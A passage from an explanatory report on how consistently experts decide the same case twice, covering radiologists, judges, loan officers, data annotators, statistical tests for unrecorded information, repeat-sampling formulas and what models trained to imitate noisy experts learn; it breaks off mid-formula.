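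In both studies, experts changed their decisions more often on cases that had divided the group the first time. They were also less confident about those cases, and the less confident they were, the more likely they were to change. For the mammograms, this held whether the majority was right or wrong. The spine data fit the same pattern but are less conclusive for cases the majority got wrong, because there were few of them.

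Flip rates varied much more between cases than between experts. Similarly, fingerprint examiners tended to change their minds on particular pairs of prints. An organisation looking for unreliable records may therefore learn more by identifying ambiguous cases than inconsistent staff.

All the repeated mammograms came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years, so every change in a radiologist's reading was between a correct all-clear and a false alarm. The data can't show how often a radiologist would catch a cancer on one reading and miss it on another.

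False alarms on the repeated mammograms tended to recur. The median radiologist judged 72% of these mammograms correctly the first time and 68% the second. If errors fell at random, as they do for the variable expert, about 42% of the decisions would have changed (0.72 × 0.32 + 0.28 × 0.68). The actual figure was half that. If the medians described a single radiologist, that radiologist would repeat about 70% of the false alarms from the first reading. This is much closer to the fixed expert than the result for fingerprint examiners, who repeated 30% of their false exclusions.

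The basic model is too simple because it treats all experts as identical. Pathologists, fingerprint examiners and firearms examiners all disagree with colleagues more often than with themselves. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports lasting differences among radiologists, whose perceptual errors were more consistent within one person than between people. An analyst with enough of a radiologist's past readings could learn that person's biases and predict them.

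The model may also fail for experts who don't weigh several cues together. Litvinova and colleagues mention people who check cues in a fixed order and stop at the first one that decides the case, and people who compare a case with remembered examples. How often such experts reverse a decision might depend less on how ambiguous the case is.

#### What fingerprint examiners notice

The cues experts use are usually invisible, but fingerprint examiners can mark theirs on the image. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues asked 170 examiners to mark the details they relied on in 22 pairs of prints each. The number of minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits) that an examiner marked as corresponding best predicted whether the examiner would identify a matching pair or call it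 inconclusive. The clarity of the prints added little to the prediction.

Examiners marked quite different numbers of minutiae on the same prints. Of the nine examiners who looked at one matching pair, six decided the crime-scene print was of no value, one called the comparison inconclusive, and two made an identification. One of those two had marked eight corresponding minutiae and rated the comparison very difficult.

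This fits the idea that decisions depend on which details an expert happens to notice. The evidence is indirect, because these were different examiners and not one examiner on two occasions. Ulery's group does note, though, that examiners also vary in what they mark when they see a print again. The decision may also partly influence the marks, since an examiner who already leans towards an identification has a reason to look for more minutiae.

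#### Choosing between two answers

When an expert gives two different answers, a patient or manager has to choose one. Litvinova and colleagues tested the rule of choosing the answer the expert was more confident about.

In the model, choosing the more confident of two conflicting decisions works well on kind cases. Suppose an expert sees the same case twice, samples five cues each time, and reaches opposite decisions. If 70% of the cues point to the right answer, picking the more confident decision, and tossing a coin if they tie, is right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for picking one at random. On a wicked case, where 70% of the cues point to the wrong answer, the same rule is right only about 26% of the time.

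The results from the radiologists and spine readers supported the first half of this prediction better than the second. When experts had changed their minds about a kind case, their more confident answer was right more often than their first. On wicked cases, the more confident answer did about as well as the first, although the model predicts it should do worse. Over all cases, taking the more confident answer beat picking one at random in both studies. It also beat always taking the second answer for the mammograms, but not for the spine X-rays.

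The spine readers gave better and more confident answers the second time. This suggests that the readers had changed between the two sessions, and that not all of their reversals were random variation. If such an improvement lasts, it can be predicted from records that include dates.

The researchers advise experts to look again at cases where they were unsure the first time, and then keep the answer they are more confident in. A second look at the cases they were confident about would rarely change anything. This advice relies on experts having some sense of how unreliable their judgment is. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, had people judge the average tilt of a set of striped patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in what they see, but not for the noise they add when they combine conflicting evidence.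 If so, experts could be overconfident on cases with conflicting evidence, which are the ones the advice is meant to help with.

### Noise in perception and reasoning

The cue model assumes that people sample evidence at random, but it doesn't specify where the randomness enters. Psychologists have tried to find out by showing people the same stimulus twice without telling them it was repeated.

#### The same noisy image twice

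In a typical experiment, someone looks for a faint signal in a grainy image. They can make a mistake because the grain happens to look like the signal, or because their own response to the image fluctuates, which is called internal noise. Counting mistakes can't separate the two causes, so the experimenter saves the exact pattern of grain and shows it again later. Misleading grain should push the person towards the same mistake both times, whereas internal noise varies between showings and may change the answer.

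Arthur Burgess and Brian Colborne used this method in the 1980s. To account for their observers' answers, they had to assume internal noise about 0.6 to 0.8 times as large as the noise in the images, according to Lu and Dosher (1999). If the variances add, internal noise would make up between 26% and 39% of the total variance.

These figures can be turned into a flip rate for a simple yes-or-no task. Let k be the ratio of internal noise to image noise, and suppose that both are normally distributed and that the observer's threshold sits exactly in the middle of the range of impressions. The impressions from the two showings then have a correlation of r = 1/(1 + k²), and

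flip rate = arccos(r) / π

The flip rate is 24% when k is 0.6 and 29% when k is 0.8. This roughly matches the experiments, in which people typically repeat about three answers in four. The tasks in those experiments are deliberately hard, so an expert with a normal caseload should flip less often.

*On Observer Internal Noise* (Burgess, 1986) divides internal noise into a constant part and a part that grows in proportion to the noise in the image. The second part dominates once the image noise is easy to see. A noisy scan would then be harder to read both because it holds less information and because the reader becomes less consistent. A hospital that recorded image quality could use it to predict which scans a radiologist is likely to read differently a second time, but not what any one reading will be.

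#### Sequences of cards

Radiologists and judges have to combine many pieces of evidence as well as detect a signal. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task to find which stage of this process adds the noise. Participants, who were not professional experts, saw two to 16 cards, each a tilted striped pattern, at about three a second. The cards came from one of two or three decks that favoured different tilts, and participants had to say which deck.

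Participants could make errors in seeing the tilts, in working out what the tilts meant, or in choosing a button at the end. Noise in the final choice should be the same size however many cards there are, but the participants' variability grew with every card. Noise in seeing should also show up when people judge a single card. Participants could tell tilts on single cards apart to within about 2.4 degrees, but poor eyesight could explain their mistakes on whole sequences only if that figure were about 21 degrees.

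When the researchers fitted all three sources at once, they attributed 89% of the excess variability in one experiment and 96% in another to reasoning, meaning how people interpreted and added up the evidence.

Such errors could still have been consistent, because someone who always gives too much weight to the last card will make the same mistake each time. In a third experiment, the researchers therefore showed every sequence twice without telling the participants. About a third of the shortfall from ideal performance came from stable biases, including overweighting recent cards and tilts near the vertical or horizontal. The other two-thirds varied from one showing to the next. In the two-deck version, participants lost 29% of the information in each card to this random variation alone.

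Here everyone saw all the cards both times, but people can still change their minds because they weigh the same evidence slightly differently each time. In the self-consistency model, the randomness is instead in which cues they come across. A checklist of features might stop experts overlooking a cue, but it wouldn't remove the noise in how they weigh the cues.

The exact shares probably don't apply to experts at work. A radiologist can look at a scan for minutes and go back to it, while the participants saw each card for a fraction of a second. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes a later visual search experiment in which noise in seeing contributed a larger share when viewing time was short. That may be relevant to the doctors who watched short films of the capillary refill test.

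#### Gambles

People also contradict themselves when all the relevant information is easy to read. Sanborn and colleagues report that people choosing between two gambles of similar average value, with the odds and prizes written out, reverse about 25% of their choices the second time. When one gamble is plainly better, for example because it has a higher chance of the large prize and the same overall chance of winning something, people contradict themselves on only about 2% to 5% of repeats. The cue model also produces more reversals on close calls than on clear ones.

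Some reversals happen because people learn or become more cautious. But even after researchers allowed for a general drift towards safer gambles, people contradicted themselves on more than 14% of repeats. In another experiment, people were still inconsistent between the 11th and 12th repetitions of the same choices.

Even internal noise is slightly predictable. Sanborn's group points out that errors in repeated estimates are correlated over time, so an estimate that is too high tends to follow others that were too high. An analyst with many closely spaced recent estimates from an expert could in principle predict a little of the next error. The correlation also affects how researchers should test repeatability, because two judgments made minutes apart may share some noise and agree more than two made months apart.

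More effort might reduce the noise, but Glimcher (2022) argues in *Efficiently irrational* that inconsistent choices reflect a trade-off, because the brain needs more energy to represent the value of each option more precisely. On that view, even a well-trained and well-motivated expert would still be somewhat inconsistent.

### The previous case

Experts usually decide cases one after another, and the last decision can affect the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that US asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires all tended to follow a decision in one direction with a decision in the other.

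The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had accepted the previous one. Courts assign these cases to judges at random and judges take them in the order of filing, so weak cases should not tend to follow strong ones. The researchers also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum, to account for changes in the mix of cases.

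An earlier draft of the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), includes a formula for turning such an effect into a share of decisions:

share of decisions reversed = 2βa(1 − a)

Here β is the size of the effect and a is the share of cases the judge grants. For a judge who grants half of all cases, this is 2 × 0.033 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.65%. The 2016 paper's figure is about 2%.

The loan officers provide the cleanest evidence, because an experiment gave them files in random order. Among officers who approved a moderate share of loans and earned a flat fee, the decision on one file changed the decision on the next in up to 9% of cases. The effect was much weaker among officers whose pay depended more on being right. It was also weaker among older, better educated and more experienced officers, and when officers spent longer on the file.

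When a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire decides whether it was inside a defined zone (a strike) or outside it (a ball). Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare pitches in the same place. An umpire was 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone. Like the other sources of inconsistency, it was strongest on ambiguous cases.

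Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is unlikely to happen by chance. A judge who has just granted asylum would then expect the next case to be weaker before opening the file. The main alternative is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weak after a strong one. For the judges and loan officers, the strength of the previous case made no difference once the researchers accounted for whether the previous decision was yes or no. That favours the gambler's fallacy, but the researchers measured case strength imperfectly and do not rule out a contrast effect.

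They found less support for other explanations. It mattered whether an approval was the latest decision or an earlier one, whereas if experts were filling a quota, only the number of recent approvals should matter. The effect was also at least as strong after umpires' obvious and correct calls, which counts against the idea that umpires were making up for a doubtful call against one team.

Records often already show who decided each case and in what order, which is enough to predict the influence of the previous case. But a difference of 3.3 percentage points explains only about 0.1% of the variance in a judge's decisions (0.033²), so knowing the previous decision would barely improve a prediction of the next one. It would help more for the loan officers on flat pay.

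### Time of day

A study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), suggests a far larger effect of the time of day. The judges' two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

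If tiredness or hunger caused the whole drop, a typical prisoner would have about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling at the start of a session and almost none at the end. Hearing the same case at both times would then produce different rulings about 65% of the time. This is about 20 times the largest effect that the previous case had on asylum judges, which is a reason to look for other explanations.

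No judge in the study heard the same case twice, so the argument depends on early and late cases being alike. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the cases were not alike. Prisoners without a lawyer were usually heard towards the end of a session, and they win parole less often at any time of day.

Glöckner (2016) used a simulation to show that sensible time management could produce a similar drop. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. A judge who can guess from the thickness of a file that a case will take a while may avoid starting it just before lunch. The last hearings before a break would then be mostly short, and so mostly refusals. A judge who behaved like this could still give each prisoner the same ruling whatever the hour.

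These replies don't rule out an effect of hunger, but they leave its size unknown. The time since the last break would help predict rulings under any of these explanations, so better predictions can't show that this time itself changes decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give judges comparable files at random times, much as the loan experiment put its files in random order.

### Randomising on purpose

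People may also give different answers because they want to. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had people choose between the same options several times. In one part of the experiment, the researchers asked the same question several times in a row, after telling participants that it would repeat. A large majority still varied their answers. They can't have forgotten what they had just chosen, and their tastes had little time to change, so at least some of them probably preferred to spread their choices across the options.

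Sanborn and colleagues describe a similar habit in experiments where people learn by trial and error which option is rewarded more often. People tend to choose each option roughly in proportion to its chance of being rewarded, rather than always choosing the better one.

Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities makes an expert less accurate when there is a right answer. Suppose a doctor believes that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have one disease and 30% have another. Always diagnosing the more common disease would be right 70% of the time. A doctor who diagnosed the two diseases at random in those proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and would change the diagnosis on 42% of repeats.

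The participants in these experiments were not experts making professional decisions, and a diagnosis differs from a choice between gambles, where either option can be reasonable. Experts may have more reason to vary their answers when none is clearly right, as when a grant reviewer has two equally good applications but can fund only one.

Researchers could learn from a record of the case how often an expert randomises, but they couldn't predict each random choice. Experts may know when they are deliberately randomising, unlike when noise affects their perception or reasoning, so researchers running a retest could ask them.

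## Can records with one decision per case show whether experts are consistent?

Records with one decision per case can show that experts are consistent on some kinds of case, but they cannot show that experts are inconsistent on the rest. When decisions on similar-looking cases differ, the experts may have been inconsistent, or they may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. Data on each case's outcome can help distinguish these explanations. The most direct way to measure how often an expert changes their decision on the same case is to slip old cases back into their work.

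### Different experts, identical records

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients as having the same features, and doctors treated 300 of them and sent the other 700 home. The records omit a faint rash that 30% of these patients had. At least three situations could have produced these numbers.

| What happened | Flip rate if the same doctor saw the same patient again |
|---|---|
| One doctor always treated patients with the rash and never treated the others | 0% |
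| Ten doctors shared the patients equally; three always treated and seven never did | 0% |
| One doctor ignored the rash and treated each patient with a probability of 0.3 | 42% |

The doctor in the first row is like the screener who could hear which callers sounded terrified. In the second row, all the variation comes from differences between doctors. Adding the doctor's name to the data would reveal those differences, but it would not help with the first row, where there is only one doctor.

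A badly fitting model can also make a consistent expert look inconsistent, even when the records include everything the expert used. For example, a doctor might treat every patient with a temperature below 35 °C or above 39 °C and nobody else, with 15% of patients in each group. If an analyst fitted a model whose prediction could only rise or only fall as temperature increased, the effects of high and low temperatures would cancel out, and the model would predict a 30% chance of treatment for nearly everyone. A more flexible model would predict every decision correctly.

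The records do put a ceiling on the flip rate. Let q be the share of matching cases that received a certain decision, and let P be the probability that a particular expert would make that decision on a particular case. Then

q(1 − q) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P across cases and experts

The average flip rate is twice the first term on the right. Since a variance cannot be negative, the flip rate is at most 2q(1 − q), if experts make each decision afresh and their policies don't change. For the 1,000 patients the maximum is 42%, so almost any flip rate remains possible. If the doctors had treated 980 of them, the maximum would be 3.9%, and even an analyst who knew nothing about rashes could conclude that the doctors would nearly always make the same decision again on such patients.

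### Finding the consistent cases

Real data seldom contain 1,000 identical patients, so an analyst needs a model to estimate which decisions were nearly certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a method for this and applied it to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which records about 15,000 calls a year. They wanted to find the cases on which the call screeners agree, so that a model could learn from the screeners' decisions in those cases and from later outcomes in the others.

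#### Predicting the decision

The analyst first trains a model to predict the probability that a screener will investigate a call, given the call's recorded features. The model has to be calibrated, so that, for example, screeners investigate about 95% of the calls to which it assigns a probability of 95%. The analyst then keeps the calls with a predicted probability below δ or above 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05.

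De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this step does not depend on having chosen the right kind of model. If the model is calibrated and the analyst checks it on n fresh cases with predictions above 1 − δ, the lower confidence limit for the true share of "investigate" decisions is

1 − δ − z × σ/√n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the decisions on those cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With δ = 0.05, 400 fresh cases and σ = 0.22, the limit is 0.95 − 1.96 × 0.22/20, or about 0.93. A crude model would make such extreme predictions for few cases, so it would miss many consistent ones. But as long as it was calibrated, it would not wrongly identify cases as consistent.

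A prediction of 60% does not show that experts are inconsistent, because it could also come from an unrecorded fact or a poor model. The researchers therefore make no claim about the cases they leave out.

The guarantee applies to the average over the set, so some calls can be exceptions. If screeners always investigated 90% of the calls in the set and decided the other 10% by coin toss, they would still investigate 95% overall. The researchers also argue that decisions in the set cannot depend on unrecorded information, because the recorded features are enough to predict them. This is nearly right, but an unrecorded fact present in 3% of the calls could reverse the decision every time, and the recorded features would still predict 97% of the decisions correctly.

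#### Checking that it isn't just one expert

A confident prediction may rest on one person's habits. The hotline's calls go to whoever is on shift, and different kinds of call arrive at different times. If one screener handled nearly all the late-night calls about a certain problem and always investigated them, the model would confidently predict an investigation. That screener would be consistent, but the data would contain almost no evidence of how colleagues would have decided the same calls.

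The second step is therefore to find out how much each prediction depends on each expert. An analyst could retrain the model many times, each time giving slightly more weight to one expert's cases. An influence function approximates the result without any retraining. For expert h and a new case x, it is

Iₕ(x) = −(1/nₕ) × ∇P(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × Σ∇Lᵢ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Σ∇Lᵢ adds up the gradients of the model's loss on the expert's own cases, which give the direction in which those cases pull the model's parameters. H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, turns this sum into a shift in the parameters. ∇P(x) turns the shift into a change in the predicted probability for case x. Dividing by nₕ, the number of cases the expert decided, keeps experts from looking influential merely because they decided many cases.

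The calculation requires a loss that can be differentiated twice, so it works for logistic regression and many neural networks but needs some approximation for models built from decision trees.

Three numbers then summarise the influences on a case. Suppose, for example, that there are four screeners and that their influences on the model's prediction of an investigation are +0.08, +0.01, −0.01 and 0.

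- The center of mass shows whether a few experts dominate. It is m₁ = Σ j × sⱼ / Σ sⱼ, where s₁ is the largest influence, ignoring signs, s₂ the next largest, and so on. Here it is (1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 + 4 × 0)/0.10, or 1.3. If all four had equal influence, it would be 2.5.
- Aligned influence, m₂, is the share of the total influence that pushes towards the predicted decision. Here it is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9.
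- Influence is negligible if even the largest one, m₃ = s₁, is tiny. Here it is 0.08, so changing the weight on the first screener would noticeably move the prediction.

The analyst keeps a case if the prediction is within δ of the expert's actual decision and the influences pass one of two tests. Either m₁ and m₂ both exceed chosen thresholds, γ₁ and γ₂, or m₃ is below a very small threshold, γ₃. In simulations with 20 experts, De-Arteaga and colleagues set γ₁ to 6, γ₂ to 0.95 and γ₃ to 0.002. The four-screener example would fail because one person dominates it.

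In one simulation, a single expert saw 95% of the women who came to an emergency department and turned all of them away. The filters kept most of that expert's habit out of a model trained on the cases that passed, but they can't remove a habit that all the experts share.

The rule drops every case where the expert's actual decision went against the prediction, so agreement among the remaining cases is 100% by construction. A measure of the experts' consistency should therefore include all the cases with extreme predictions, even the ones the rule drops.

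### Using outcomes to detect unrecorded information

Many cases will have middling predictions, and for these an analyst can look at outcomes. When doctors treat only some of a group of seemingly identical patients, the treated patients should turn out no sicker than the others if the doctors chose on a whim, but should more often turn out seriously ill if the doctors were responding to a real symptom that the data omit.

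Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that once the recorded features are known, the expert's decision carries no further information about the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
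3. Make an artificial dataset by tossing a coin for each pair and swapping its two decisions if the coin lands heads. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the number of errors in the real data with the numbers in the artificial datasets. If the real number is lower than nearly all of them, the expert probably used something that the data omit.

Only some pairs matter, because if a doctor admitted both patients, swapping the decisions changes nothing. But suppose the doctor admitted one and sent the other home, and only the admitted patient turned out to need hospital care. Swapping these two correct decisions would make both wrong.

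#### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within that time.

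The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in two, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors' decisions had been unrelated to the outcomes, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The doctors were evidently using something beyond the score. For example, they might have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine facts.

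The doctors were still less accurate than a simple rule. They admitted 86% of the patients and made the right decision for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right for 66%, but would have missed 3% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with 1% for the doctors. An expert can use information missing from the data and still be less accurate than a formula without it, so poor accuracy alone does not show that an expert's deviations from a formula are noise.

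The result has two other possible explanations. First, admission can affect what happens to a patient, for instance by making an urgent procedure more likely. The researchers think this was a small problem because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because they could see whether discharged patients came back. Second, the nine facts leave out which hospital a patient attended. If one hospital received sicker patients and admitted more of them, some of the 42 pairs could reflect this difference, even if no doctor could tell similar patients apart.

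#### What counts as noise

The test defines noise as variation unrelated to the outcome, which is different from deciding the same case differently a second time. Alur and colleagues mention evidence that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. The test would count this effect as noise because a football score has no bearing on the case. But a judge who was always harsher after a loss could be completely predictable, and would give the same sentence again after another loss.

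A positive result therefore shows that at least some of the variation among identical records is informative. A negative result would not show that the experts are inconsistent, because they could be consistently following an irrelevant fact.

#### Later versions

The 2023 test shows that experts add information on average, but it doesn't show in which cases they do. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, each made up of patients with identical scores on all nine facts. Most groups had only a handful of patients, which is too few to judge the doctors' decisions group by group.

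Their solution is to merge patients who look the same to every model of a chosen type. Formally, no model f of that type may have more than a tiny covariance with the outcome inside a group:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) uses shallow decision trees to reduce more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. The doctors' decisions still added information about the patients' outcomes. According to the paper, a large enough covariance between the expert's decisions and the outcome within such a group proves that no model of the chosen type (here, shallow decision trees) can fully account for what the expert adds.

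Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much one source of information adds to another:

added value = R(decisions and new information) − R(decisions alone)

R is the average payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. The researchers compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five AI models, using blood tests related to heart problems as the outcome. Combining the reports with any one of the models gave more information about the outcome than either gave alone. The measure quantifies the useful part of an expert's judgment. The rest could be random or a stable habit unrelated to the outcome, so the flip rate is still unknown.

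### Annotators who judge the same item twice

Developers of AI systems also pay people to create labels, for example by marking offensive posts or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Researchers could fairly easily ask these annotators to label the same items twice, but they seldom check consistency this way. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation.

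The researchers then ran their own test, asking crowdworkers to label 50 items from each of four datasets twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds of all four tasks.

| Task | Same annotator, two weeks later | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
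| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Annotators disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of repeats and with each other on 33.3% of comparisons, so the first rate was 77% of the second. For pathologists reading skin biopsies, the equivalent figure was 73%. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both kinds of agreement should be higher on ordinary items.

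As with the radiologists, self-agreement varied more across items than across people, with a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points across items and 4.3 across annotators. Part of this gap is sampling error, because each item had only 16 repeats while each annotator had 200. After removing the variation expected from chance alone, the standard deviations are roughly 12 points for items and 3 for annotators.

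Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement together would show why people disagree. An item may be a matter of taste if annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, and ambiguous if they also change their own labels. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward", but these categories did not match the agreement rates. This was a weak test of the idea, because the two researchers had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

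#### Preferences between chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and small studies suggest that many of these preferences are unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days without seeing their earlier ones. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Choices of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on answers people had called "much better".

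In another study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on five-point scales and later rated some pairs again, disguised by reversing the order of the two answers. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the scale. If annotators could give only whole numbers, every change was at least one point, so they changed at most 33% of their repeated ratings on any scale.

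An expert can also be consistent about one part of a task and not another. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, repeating the work after intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. These figures come from one person and may not apply to anyone else.

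#### Accidental repeats

Some records contain the same case twice by chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. In 136 pairs (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

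In 44 of the 136 pairs, the exchanges were identical. The researchers judged that the annotator probably had no real opinion in 25 of these, as with the greeting, and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. They chose the 44 pairs because the ratings differed, so they illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may account for some of this difference, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

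### Planting repeats

An organisation can measure how consistent its experts are by giving them disguised copies of cases they have already decided. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items would be a useful check on training data. The repeats should be a random sample of ordinary cases.

To test whether an expert is consistent, researchers have to show them the whole case again. If a hospital showed a doctor only the recorded features, an unrecorded rash would be missing, and a doctor who always bases the decision on the rash would have to guess. It is therefore easy to repeat a case that consists of a scan, a document or a recorded call, but not one that depends on a conversation with a patient.

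The delay between repeats also matters. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that varied it, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, annotators became less consistent as the delay grew. Most of the other papers that reported self-agreement repeated items within a single session.

Paying people for consistency would undermine the measurement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some items twice and basing their pay partly on how often the two labels agree. An annotator could earn the full amount by giving every item the same label.

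#### How many repeats?

If the true flip rate is f and an organisation wants to estimate it to within E with 95% confidence, the number of repeats it needs is about

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / E²

Estimating a flip rate of 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 246 repeats. Halving the margin quadruples the number of repeats.

| Expected flip rate | Repeats for ±5 points | Repeats for ±2.5 points |
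|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 292 |
| 10% | 139 | 554 |
| 20% | 246 | 984 |
| 30% | 323 | 1,291 |

These figures are for a whole group of experts. Estimating the rate separately for each of 20 experts would take 20 times as many repeats. The formula also treats every repeat as independent, although some experts flip more than others. If each expert receives m repeats and one expert's flips have a correlation of ρ, the organisation should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten repeats each and a correlation of 0.05, it would need 357 repeats instead of 246.

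An organisation that expects almost no flips can use 150 repeats to check whether the flip rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no flips would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is lower.

Existing records can show where repeats would be most useful. If experts made the same decision in 98% of a group of cases, the flip rate can't be above about 4%, so repeating those cases would reveal little. The 1,000 patients of whom doctors treated 30% are a better choice, because their flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. If the hospital could show the doctors a sample of these patients again and the doctors changed 14% of their decisions, a third of the variation in the records (14/42) would be noise, and the rest would come from unrecorded facts or lasting differences between doctors.

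## What does a model learn when it is trained to imitate experts' decisions?

A model that imitates experts learns how often they make each decision on each kind of case. If it then always makes their most common decision, it avoids their random errors but repeats their consistent ones. It can therefore become more accurate than the experts, but only where their errors are random.

Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the main purpose is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, and developers don't generally intend the model to outperform the expert. Some models have still outperformed the experts they imitated, for example in chess and psychiatric diagnosis.

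### Imitating the variable expert and the fixed expert

Two hypothetical experts have each made a huge number of decisions between two options. The variable expert errs at random on 20% of occasions, and the fixed expert always errs on the same 20% of cases. A developer trains one model on each expert's records, which include every detail that distinguishes the cases. For each case, the model assigns a probability to each option, and its penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's actual decision. With enough data, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the expert's probability of choosing each option in each case.

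The model of the variable expert learns to give the right answer a probability of 80% in every case. If it draws its decisions at random from those probabilities, it will be right 80% of the time, like the expert. If it always picks the more probable decision, it will be right every time but will agree with only 80% of the expert's labels, because the other 20% are wrong.

A model trained on an expert who always decides the same case the same way learns probabilities of 0 and 1, so drawing a decision at random from those probabilities gives the same result as picking the more probable one. The model can match every label, which means it also copies every mistake the expert made.

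| | Variable expert | Fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a model that picks the usual decision | 100% | 80% |
| Its agreement with new labels from the expert | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a model that draws at random | 80% | 80% |
| Its agreement with new labels from the expert | 68% | 100% |

A model learns the fixed expert's errors only if the records show which cases trigger them. Suppose the expert is a doctor who misjudges every patient who speaks quietly and judges the rest correctly, and the records don't mention voices. If 20% of patients with the same recorded features speak quietly, 20% of their labels are wrong. The model can't distinguish these errors from random ones, and it avoids them by picking the most common decision for those features. If the hospital starts to record how loudly patients speak, a new model could learn to repeat the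 doctor's mistake, so more detailed records can make an imitator worse.

### Accuracy scores measured against human labels

Developers often report a model's accuracy as the share of test cases on which it matches a human label. For the two models that pick the usual decision, this score ranks the worse one higher. The model that makes no errors scores 80%, and the one that is wrong on a fifth of cases scores 100%.

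If the labels contain only random errors, a developer can correct for them. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the error rate of the labels. On a two-way decision, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

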